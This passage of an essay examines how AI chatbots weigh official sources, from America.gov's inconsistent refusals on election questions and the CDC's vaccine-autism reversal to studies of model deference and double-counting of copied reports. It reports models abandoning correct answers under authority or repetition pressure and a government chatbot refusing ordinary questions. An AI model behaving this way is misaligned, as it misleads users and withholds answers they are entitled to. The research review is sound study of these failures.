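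The chatbot's answers were just as inconsistent the next day. AFP reported in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the chatbot refused a question about election fraud that it had answered the day before, but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reported that the chatbot refused to answer her at about 9:15 that morning, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time her article appeared, the chatbot was answering her again.

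Legum concluded that the administration had censored the chatbot. That is plausible, because the refusals started during the launch event and covered subjects that were awkward for Trump. But a former government technology official told Lotz that the refusals could have innocent causes. Election questions may fall close to whatever limit the chatbot has on political topics, so whether it answers may depend partly on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently.

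America.gov may reuse a response for up to two hours, so five reporters who ask the same question in one morning may all see the same stored answer. Their five reports would then be only one observation of how the chatbot behaves. Chance and stored answers could explain much of the unevenness in its responses, but they don't easily explain why so many refusals began at the same time. A change to the chatbot's instructions probably explains that, though the change could as easily have come from a worried engineer as from the White House.

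Publishing the America.gov chatbot's instructions would largely settle this. Trump's own order lets vendors demonstrate a model's neutrality by disclosing its system prompt, but the government hasn't published the chatbot's. When Axios asked the chatbot about its instructions, the chatbot replied that it could not share them.

### A second opinion from the same source

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of his supporters that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" and let them check their own medical advice. Gounder reported that Kennedy claimed AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country could.

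The bioethicist Zeke Emanuel disagreed, replying that AI gathers up the medical literature, so "what you’re actually getting is medical expertise" (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). Emanuel is right that a chatbot trained on that literature can't serve as an outside check on it, but the chatbot can still be a useful check on a doctor or agency that has departed from it. The CDC, which Kennedy oversees, had done so in November 2025.

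America.gov can't provide an independent check on federal health advice, because its answers cite agencies overseen by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If a patient's doctor follows CDC advice and the patient then asks a chatbot that draws on CDC pages, both answers come from the same source.

Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong. One would expect this from a system that copies its sources, since many federal health pages are still sound. For example, after Trump claimed in August that the country required 72 "jabs" for children, Legum checked the claim with the chatbot. Its answer was correct: the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and does not require 72 shots.

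A rule to rely on official sources works better for some questions than others. Britain's government launched a similar chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that it runs on Anthropic's Claude and draws its answers from official government information. If someone asks when a tax return is due, the government's statement is close to the best possible evidence, because the government sets the deadline. But governments don't decide whether a vaccine causes autism, so an official page on that question is only as good as the research behind it and the process that produced it.

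Anthropic's constitution permits the businesses and agencies that deploy Claude to limit it to one set of documents, since under the constitution Claude should respect their reasonable product decisions. But a model limited in this way can't match its confidence to evidence it never sees, so the developer's rule that it should do so has little effect on questions where an official source is wrong.

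### The evidence on vaccines and autism

The modern dispute began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a paper that described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders and suggested a possible link to the MMR vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. The journalist Brian Deer had found that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000.

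The largest single study of MMR and autism came from Denmark in 2019. Anders Hviid's team followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were 7% less likely to be diagnosed than unvaccinated ones, with a range of uncertainty from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that MMR protects against autism.

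The same range includes a 2% increase in risk, so the study can't rule that out. Because about 1% of the children had autism, such an increase would add about two cases for every 10,000 children, and no study of practical size could exclude an effect that small. The study does exclude, with high confidence, any effect large enough to explain the rise in autism diagnoses.

In Yokohama, Japan, the share of children who received MMR fell from about 70% of those born in 1988 to none of those born in 1993 or later, yet autism diagnoses continued to rise. An American study of about 95,000 children looked separately at those with an autistic older sibling, who are more likely to be autistic themselves, and also found no added risk from MMR. That study addresses the objection that vaccines might harm only a vulnerable minority too small to show up in the average, though it can't test every possible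 minority.

Critics have also blamed vaccine ingredients for autism. Manufacturers removed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001, but autism diagnoses kept rising. In 2025 a Danish team compared 1.2 million children who had received different amounts of aluminium from vaccines by age two, and found that autism was not more common among those who had received more.

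Only about 1% of the children in the aluminium study had received no aluminium from vaccines, so it mainly compares larger doses with smaller ones. This limitation matters because the CDC's revised page makes a claim about "infant vaccines" in general, as Larson (2025), a pharmacologist, noted in a formal complaint about the page. Researchers have tested some infant vaccines less directly than MMR, but there is no good evidence linking any of them to autism.

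Kennedy's failure to find evidence of a link adds a little to this, since he had strong reason to announce any he found. But Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that he has conducted the research in private, so outsiders can't see what he examined.

### When the official body changes its answer

Medical societies contradicted the CDC almost immediately. The American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 good studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link.

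An AI system that deferred to official bodies had to decide which one to follow. The table compares some simple rules.

| Rule | Answer before the change | Answer after it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the CDC's text | No link | A link has not been ruled out | Changes without new research |
| Follow the CDC's heading | No link | No link | Right only because of a political deal |
| Follow the newest official statement | No link | The CDC's view, then the WHO's weeks later | The last to publish wins |
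| Follow most official bodies | No link | No link | Counts bodies that share the same studies |
| Report each body's position | All agree | They disagree | Leaves out what each relied on |
| Follow the direct evidence | No link with MMR | No link with MMR | The system must judge evidence well |

The heading stayed because of a promise Kennedy made around his confirmation as health secretary. According to Axios (2025), he told Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, that he would not remove government vaccine guidance. Both the new text and the old heading above it are therefore there for political reasons, and neither shows what the CDC's scientists think now.

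A system could keep using CDC statements as evidence if it adjusted for how the agency produced them. Suppose the agency's scientists would judge a question like this correctly 95% of the time. Their statement that a link was likely would have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of a link, and would raise a system's estimate of the chance of a link from 1% to 16%. If there were a 90% chance that political appointees would have published the same statement whatever the scientists thought, the ratio would fall to 1.1 and the estimate would rise only to about 1.1%.

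The CDC actually claimed only that studies hadn't ruled out a link. This is weaker than the statement in this example, which is one more reason for it to have little effect.

The reversal also shouldn't cancel the agency's earlier verdict. The studies that CDC scientists relied on still exist, and researchers outside the United States produced many of them. If politics or drug company money shaped the earlier verdict too, as a sceptic could argue, that verdict would count for less, but the Danish and Japanese results would not, because the CDC's leadership didn't control them.

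People who had relied on the CDC had to make the same adjustment. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation, a research charity, told ABC 17 News that her organisation had been sending families to the CDC's website for years. ASAN (2025), an advocacy group run by autistic people, told its members to rely instead on sources such as the American Academy of Pediatrics.

Rejecting everything the CDC published would have been a mistake, though. One autism researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. A system that blocked the whole website would have lost that information, so it makes more sense to judge the reliability of each claim than of the agency as a whole.

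Someone who drops the CDC whenever it disagrees with them and turns to a medical society that agrees isn't really deferring to either. A vaccine sceptic could do the same in reverse, and many did when they embraced the CDC's revised page. To avoid this, an AI system needs a test that it would apply to any official body, whichever way the body's position had changed. The test could be whether the body's own specialists had reviewed the new statement and whether new research had prompted it. The CDC's page failed both parts. The British officials who dropped the peanut advice in 2009 would have passed at least the first.

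## Do current models defer to rank, even when it is wrong?

Most of the models tested defer to rank. They favour claims from official or expert sources, and many drop a correct answer when such a source contradicts it. The effect varies widely, and one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, hardly changed its answers. But much of the evidence comes from small or old models, and nearly all of it from questions whose answers nobody disputes.

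### Governments before newspapers, newspapers before individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were fictional, no model could have learned the answer in training. The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which anyone can download and which are now old.

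The researchers first recorded how probable a model made each answer when neither table had a source. They then named a source for each table and measured the change. If a model gave one date a probability of 50% at first, and 70% once a government agency supported it and a social media user supported the other date, its preference for the agency would be 20 points. Subtracting the first figure removes any bias towards the date itself. The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first.

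Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, governments ranked first, newspapers second, and the other two last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles made little difference.

Much of this is sensible. The invented agencies included civil registries, which would know a person's date of birth better than a stranger online. Schuster and colleagues describe the ranking without endorsing it, and point out that lobbyists can capture institutions. So the experiment shows that models use rank when they have no other evidence, but not that they rely on it too much. More worryingly, most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although the tables gave them no good way to decide.

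Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably show which one has more influence on its answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source but gave the other more weight.

### Repetition can outweigh rank

Schuster and colleagues then gave the lower-ranked side more support. A government agency backed one answer, and social media users backed the other in one of three ways.

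| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 points |

A reader who counted sources would respond equally to the first two arrangements and ignore the third. The models responded almost as strongly to one user's repeated table as to two users with a table each, so repetition explains most of the shift. Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim. Their preference for official sources therefore gives little protection against a false claim that many websites have copied.

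Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers took a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained a copy of it to minimise

0.2 × D₁ + 0.8 × D₂

D₁ is the gap between the copy's answers and the original model's answers when no table repeats. D₂ is the gap between the copy's answers when a table repeats and the original's answers when it doesn't. The copy therefore learns to answer as if it had seen each table once.

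This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source by 79% and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government. It worked even though the training examples included only newspapers and private individuals. But the method preserves whatever ranking the model already had, so a model that trusted officials too much before training would still do so afterwards.

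### When the expert is wrong

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. The line attributed an answer, such as B, to a person of a stated rank, without giving reasons. The ranks rose from high school student to professor in mathematics, and from student to senior practitioner in law and medicine. They tested 11 models, all open and fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

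The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without any endorsement.

| Who endorsed an answer | Change in accuracy if the endorsement was right | Change if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
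| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

A wrong endorsement from a physician reduced the model's accuracy to 18.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The model also became more confident, meaning it concentrated its probability on fewer answers. After a wrong endorsement from a student, it became slightly less confident.

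These figures don't show that listening to physicians is a bad policy. If a share s of physicians' endorsements are right, this model gains 38.1s points from the right ones and loses 35.6(1 − s) from the wrong ones, so it benefits overall if s exceeds about 48%. Real physicians would probably do better than that on exam questions. The result is more worrying where someone can make up a physician's endorsement, or where the whole profession is wrong, as it was about peanuts in 2000.

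Other results fit the pattern less well. Qwen2.5-14B became 18 points more accurate on the same questions when a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer. This is hard to explain as deference, and suggests that merely adding a line to the question can change how well a small model answers.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which normally write out intermediate steps before they answer, were about as susceptible as the others. I think their evidence is weak. They measured each model's probabilities for the answer letters instead of letting it write a response, so the reasoning models probably had no chance to reason. Without any endorsement, two of the four scored 26% and 28% on these medical questions, barely better than guessing.

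In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models, including some newer ones, trivia questions and let them write their own answers. They then repeated the questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, changed 45% to 88% of their correct answers to the wrong one in the note. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open models, a hedged note changed the fewest answers and one containing the word "verified" changed the most.

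It is reasonable to give some weight to a source labelled "verified", since the word implies that somebody has checked the claim. But anyone can put the word on a web page, and these models could already give the right answer.

Most of the eight models yielded less to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a verified source. In three open models, Kumar and Chopra identified the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement. Removing that pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the corresponding pattern for users cut it by 11 points at most. Training a model to stop flattering its users may therefore barely reduce its deference to sources.

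### Correct answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Changing an answer after an expert objects helps if the first answer was wrong and hurts if it was right. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) counted both outcomes. A model read an excerpt from a medical abstract, scientific paper or contract and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers then told the model that another assistant, "specialized in" the subject, had given the opposite answer, and let it reconsider. In other runs, the second assistant was anonymous or absent.

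Suppose that a share a of a model's first answers is correct, and that it abandons a share h of its correct answers and repairs a share b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rises only if (1 − a)b is greater than ah, or equivalently if

b/h > a/(1 − a)

GPT-4o mini answered 87% of questions correctly at first, so to avoid losing accuracy, it needed to be 6.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. It was only 1.7 times as likely. Out of every 100 questions, it lost about 15 correct answers and corrected about 4 wrong ones.

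| Model | Questions | Right at first | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,986 | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,984 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,987 | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,989 | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 points |
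| Mistral 7B | 1,980 | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 points |
| *Newer* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 250 | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 250 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | −4.8 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 226 | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 249 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 points |

The newer models generally abandoned fewer correct answers, but the comparison is rough because Tang and Lin used different prompts for the two groups. Each newer model's repair rate is also based on fewer than 30 wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired four wrong answers and abandoned three correct ones, a net gain of one. GPT-5.6-terra did not do much better than GPT-4o mini.

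The other assistant's rank only partly explains why models abandoned correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous, almost as many as when it was a specialist. Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned fewer for the specialist than for the anonymous assistant. To better isolate the effect of rank, Tang and Lin had the anonymous and specialist assistants make the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label made three older models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often. For the four newer models together, the increase was 2.0 points (uncertainty range 0.7 to 3.3).

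The "specialist" in these tests always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model had been right, which was most of the time. A real specialist would be much more useful. If a model is right 87% of the time, a specialist is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the specialist will be right in about 74% of their disagreements. A model that treated the label as accurate should therefore have switched nearly always, yet GPT-4o mini switched only 18% of the time. But the models were told to rely only on the excerpt, which usually contained the answer, so the test is better evidence about whether a model can stick to the documents it is given than about whether it defers too much to experts in general.

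Some simple changes in wording reduced this deference. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8% of the time, but 1.4% of the time when the wording added that the specialist "may be wrong". Three older models abandoned 171 correct answers, but 76 when told to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This instruction worked less well when the specialist gave an argument, and it made no significant difference to the four newer models.

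### Paying for an expert's answer

A model can also defer by asking for an expert's answer when it would do better to give its own. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models either answer a question themselves or take an expert's answer for a points deduction. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. With the largest deduction, 1.5 points, a model that took the expert's answer scored −0.5 at best, so it would always score more by answering the question itself, even wrongly. The models still asked the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

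A model should consult the expert when its own chance of being right is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for asking. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should therefore have made the models ask 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. For judging a consensus, this is more troubling than the lost score, because a system that treats a 60% expert much like a 95% one can't give a weak consensus less weight than a strong one.

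The models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers. But when they had to combine accuracy and cost to choose the better option, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always making the same choice would score 50%. Five of the seven models asked the expert more often when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake. The models may have reacted more to the mention of an expert's terms than to the terms themselves.

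These seven models were small or medium-sized, and You et al. had switched off their reasoning. They had also excluded models that almost always or almost never asked for free help. Behaviour varied widely in a larger set of 46 models, which ranged up to GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time.

In a separate trivia test, a simple program outside the models applied the rule above to the same model and expert answers. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The program did about as well using each model's overall accuracy as using the model's confidence on each question.

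### Do models that look after users' interests side with experts?

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested whether a model votes more like the experts when it considers what is good for a person instead of what the person wants. They invented 100 American voters and gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all now old, a short biography of each. In one condition the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. In the other, it scored from 0 to 100 how well each vote would serve the voter. In the simpler version of this, the researchers combined two scores:

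value of a vote = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

They then chose the vote with the higher value. A small α puts most of the weight on the long term.

When long-term interests counted most, three of the four models moved closer overall to the expert consensus on five policies, such as putting fluoride in water. The exception was GPT-4o mini, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on how the question was worded. Across all four models, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

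But the same method moved votes towards the models' default positions on policies where experts have no consensus. Support for more immigration, which the models favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. Across the contested policies, simulated Republicans agreed with a model's default 19% of the time when the model predicted their votes and about 62% when it judged their long-term interests.

The movement towards experts is hard to interpret because every model's default opinion agreed with the experts on all five consensus policies. A model that followed the experts would therefore have voted the same way as one that followed its own opinion. Since the models drifted towards their own opinions even without a consensus to follow, that drift probably accounts for at least part of the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need policies on which a model's default opinion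 contradicts the experts.

The list of consensus policies also includes requiring vaccination for school entry. Whether to require it is partly a question of values, so a model that sides with experts on it may be deferring to them beyond their expertise.

### Questions that people really dispute

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) is the closest test to real use. It put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small, old open models, with some simulated users neutral and others sceptical. When asked a single question, none of the models presented both sides to a sceptic as equally credible. Qwen2.5 7B softened its tone but kept its position. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker.

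Mistral 7B hardly changed its answers on climate change. Cheon found that its internal activity distinguished sceptical users from neutral ones much less clearly than the other two models' did, so its answers may have stayed stable because it barely detected the users' doubt. In longer conversations, Llama's statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths grew stronger. These results mostly come from counting phrases, which is a crude measure of the position an answer takes.

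Cheon's results show that these models often stick to a consensus when users pressure them, but they don't show whether the models weighed the evidence or memorised the answer.

The other experiments don't test how a model behaves when a respected body takes a position that the research doesn't support. Some use invented facts, so the model has only the source to go on, which probably exaggerates how much rank would matter on a subject it has read about. Others use trivia and exam questions, which have known answers, and the researchers decide how often the expert is wrong.

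Real institutions also usually give reasons. CBS News reported that when the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, the US health department said agencies had ignored or dismissed research on possible biological mechanisms. Tang and Lin found that adding an argument made five models change their answers 13 to 36 percentage points more often, although those prompts also differed in length. Tests that use one-line endorsements may therefore understate how easily an official statement could sway a model. But the finding on the MMR vaccine appears many times in training data, which could make models harder to sway on that question than on trivia.

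The CDC's reversal would make a good test. Researchers could give a model the same vaccine studies with either the old CDC statement or the new one, then check whether its answer changes.

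## Can current models tell independent evidence from repetition?

Current models can often tell that two reports come from one source when someone asks, but many still count them as separate evidence when they judge a claim. The strongest models weigh dependent reports almost perfectly if a prompt states exactly how the reports depend on one another, but real documents rarely include this information.

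An AI system needs this ability to judge how much a consensus is worth.

### How often is a second report a copy?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% shared most of their wording with an article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many of the matching articles.

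They then classified 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed the article. Eight pairs repeated a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, such as two pages with the same login notice. A chatbot that finds a claim on five news sites may therefore have found only one agency report. The study covers only news, so it can't show how often health bodies or professional societies repeat one another.

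### Do copies persuade a model?

Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about people who don't exist, such as where someone was born. The models had no prior information about these people, so the reports were almost the only evidence. The table shows how often each model called a false claim true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints and a note that they share a source | Three reports in different words |
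|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three reprints contain no more information than one report, so a model should accept the claim equally often after either. Llama 3.2 and phi4, small models that run on an ordinary computer, clearly failed this test, and the note about the shared source did not significantly change their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so the copies could barely raise its acceptance rate.

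Both the number of reports and the number of outlets mattered. When all three reprints came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A press release that many outlets reprint would therefore persuade these models more than one that a single outlet runs repeatedly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report but none after three reports with a note that they were really one, when it should still have accepted about 64%. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. But making it choose between "true" and "false" exaggerates this mistake. When it could also answer "unsure", it was unsure about 89% of the false claims after one report and all of them after three reprints with the note, which is nearly consistent. The extra option also exposed double counting, because without the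 note, three reprints raised the share of false claims it called true from 11% to 59%.

Notes about sources can mislead a model too. When Metales and colleagues described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. But a false note that three reprints were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance. Someone might therefore make a model doubt a sound consensus by claiming that its supporters had all copied one another.

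### Recognising a shared study and counting it anyway

One clinical trial often produces several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models treat such papers as separate evidence. In one example, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces how often adults with episodic migraine have attacks. The model starts with the main report of the STRIVE trial. Two other papers support the claim: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

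In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw both of these papers and had to say which one added independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all 10 calls, five with the papers in each order. In another task, it saw the STRIVE report with only the later STRIVE analysis and judged how well the two together supported the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five calls. The results were identical for an asthma drug and a type of kidney disease drug.

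This mistake could make a reader much too confident. Suppose a positive trial is ten times as likely if a drug works as if it doesn't, and someone gives a new drug a 10% chance of working. One positive trial raises that to 53%, and a second independent one to 92%. A reader who counts two papers from one trial as two trials would also reach 92%, when the answer should be close to 53%.

GPT-5.5 made the mistake only when a paper from the same trial reported something new. In all 45 calls where the added item was an exact repeat or there was no added item, it described the evidence as duplicate or unchanged.

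The prompt for the comparison also defined independent evidence as coming from a different trial or group of participants, while the prompt for the overall judgement didn't define it. GPT-5.5 may therefore have used "independent corroboration" loosely, to mean support from another paper. The mark also doesn't show how much more confident the model became. But people who ask a chatbot about a drug won't define independence for it either, so the mistake would still matter in practice.

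Krishna and colleagues then told models to group papers by trial before making the overall judgement. The prompt gave each paper's trial identifier and explained that several papers from one trial could add detail but not count as separate trials. In two further examples, on early HIV treatment and lung cancer, the prompt reduced GPT-5.5's mistakes from 4 out of 5 calls to none, and the model still counted the separate trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still counted the same trial twice in every call.

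Repeated calls on the same papers show how stable an answer is, but they don't add new cases. The GPT-5.5 results therefore rest on five main examples, enough to show that the gap exists but not how common it is.

### Do models use the other things they recognise?

The same gap appears with other kinds of information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8, which is no better than guessing between two answers. They asked each model, in separate calls, which source had the better record and which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped the records to see whether the model changed its answer.

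With everything else equal, a sensible reader would side with the better source, and so would change sides when the records are swapped. GPT-6 Sol did this every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time, but the swap changed its choices by only 6.3 percentage points.

Models handled shared origin better in one part of this study. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 2.0 percentage points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second speaker passed on the same observation, and by 58.7 when the second speaker had a separate observation. For GPT-5.4, the difference between a shared and a separate observation was 75.0 points. These scenarios stated which observation each speaker was passing on, which may explain why the models handled them better than the small models handled reprints.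 The difference also varied by scenario, and for GPT-6 Sol it was 42.3 points in this test but 0.7 in another arrangement of the same kinds of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap in three Qwen models. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source added nothing, but a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64.4 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, barely responded to the sources' records under any of these prompts, but the rule made it more responsive to whether observations were separate. As with the clinical trials, telling some models how to use information helped them more than organising it neatly.

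A model can even adopt an answer it has judged wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on 12 models, in which a tool or another outside source proposed an answer. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when an outside source proposed it.

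They describe what happens to a model's view with the formula

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × effect of the report

where the odds compare two possible answers and w is the weight that the model gives to what it believed before. A model that follows Bayes' rule has w = 1. In tests on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model is 90% sure of one answer over another, its odds are 9 to 1. With w = 0.4, it treats them as about 2.4 to 1, as if it had been only 71% sure, before it even takes the report into account.

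Models were also more easily persuaded by errors that they tended to make themselves. In one of Kawada and Kellis's examples, a calculator gives 137 for a sum whose answer is 127. If a model already leans towards 137, the calculator seems to confirm it. Treating the calculator's answer as confirmation would be reasonable if the two had reached 137 independently, but it should count for less if 137 is a mistake that the calculator often makes.

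The same problem could arise when a chatbot searches the web. A page that seems to confirm what the model remembers may repeat a text the model was trained on, so the page and the model's memory may not be independent sources.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A natural remedy is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this in a setting where they could calculate the correct answer exactly. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the prompt gives the starting probability of each. Two sources each independently form a view of the state and issue three reports. Any single report is right 65% of the time.

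What varies is the correlation between the errors of reports from one source. At 0 they err separately, and at 1 they always match.

Suppose both states are equally likely at the start. Source A reports 1 three times, while source B reports 1, 0 and 1. Each independent report of a 1 multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Source B's 0 cancels one of its 1s, so its three reports count as one independent report of a 1. Source A's reports count as between one and three, depending on how correlated they are.

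| Correlation between errors | What source A is worth | Correct probability that the state is 1 | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 reports | 92% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 84% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 80% | 78% |

Counting each source once is therefore too cautious unless its reports are exact copies, and it reduces accuracy most when the reports' errors are independent. Shao and colleagues compared models' answers with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The next table shows the answers' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when the reports' errors were independent.

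| Model | Typical error without the instruction | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 points | 21 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Under 0.1 points | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 points | 21 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 points | 25 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction. When given it, they followed it correctly in all 744 cases and so discarded useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna had often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction led it to use the reports a little more, which improved its answers slightly, even though it rarely followed the instruction correctly.

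The instruction did help when reports from one source were exact copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 had counted such copies almost as if they were independent, and the instruction cut its typical error from 18 points to 3. Two older open models also improved. The two leading models were right with or without the instruction, since counting each source once is correct when the reports are exact copies.

A more careful note worked better for the models that were already accurate. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source can add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount them. With this note, Opus 5.5 and Sol remained almost perfectly accurate, but the weaker models improved little.

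This is strong evidence that the best models can do the calculation, but the prompt gave them every number they needed. The comparison between models is also not entirely fair, because Opus 5.5 and Sol could reason before answering, while the other two had reasoning turned off. Haiku still wrote out some working, and when it was told not to in a later run, its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

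For a real consensus, nobody knows the exact correlation between two health agencies' errors, such as 0.3. A system would have to estimate it, and a rule that counts each agency once would assume a value for it.

### Removing copies before the model sees them

Another approach is to change what the model reads. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim had one original report and ten reprints. A program grouped articles with similar wording and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. With this filter, phi4 accepted 33% of false claims instead of 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 47% instead of 63%. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points across the four models.

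The program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten reprints is 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Any reprint it misses looks like a second source, so a propagandist can raise the chance of getting one past the program by making more reprints.

Rewording was a bigger problem. Three AI models each rewrote 200 articles, and the program detected none of the rewrites, so Metales and colleagues added a test that compares names, dates and figures. It treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. For example, an article with ten such details, only two of them new, probably contains no separate reporting. The test detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

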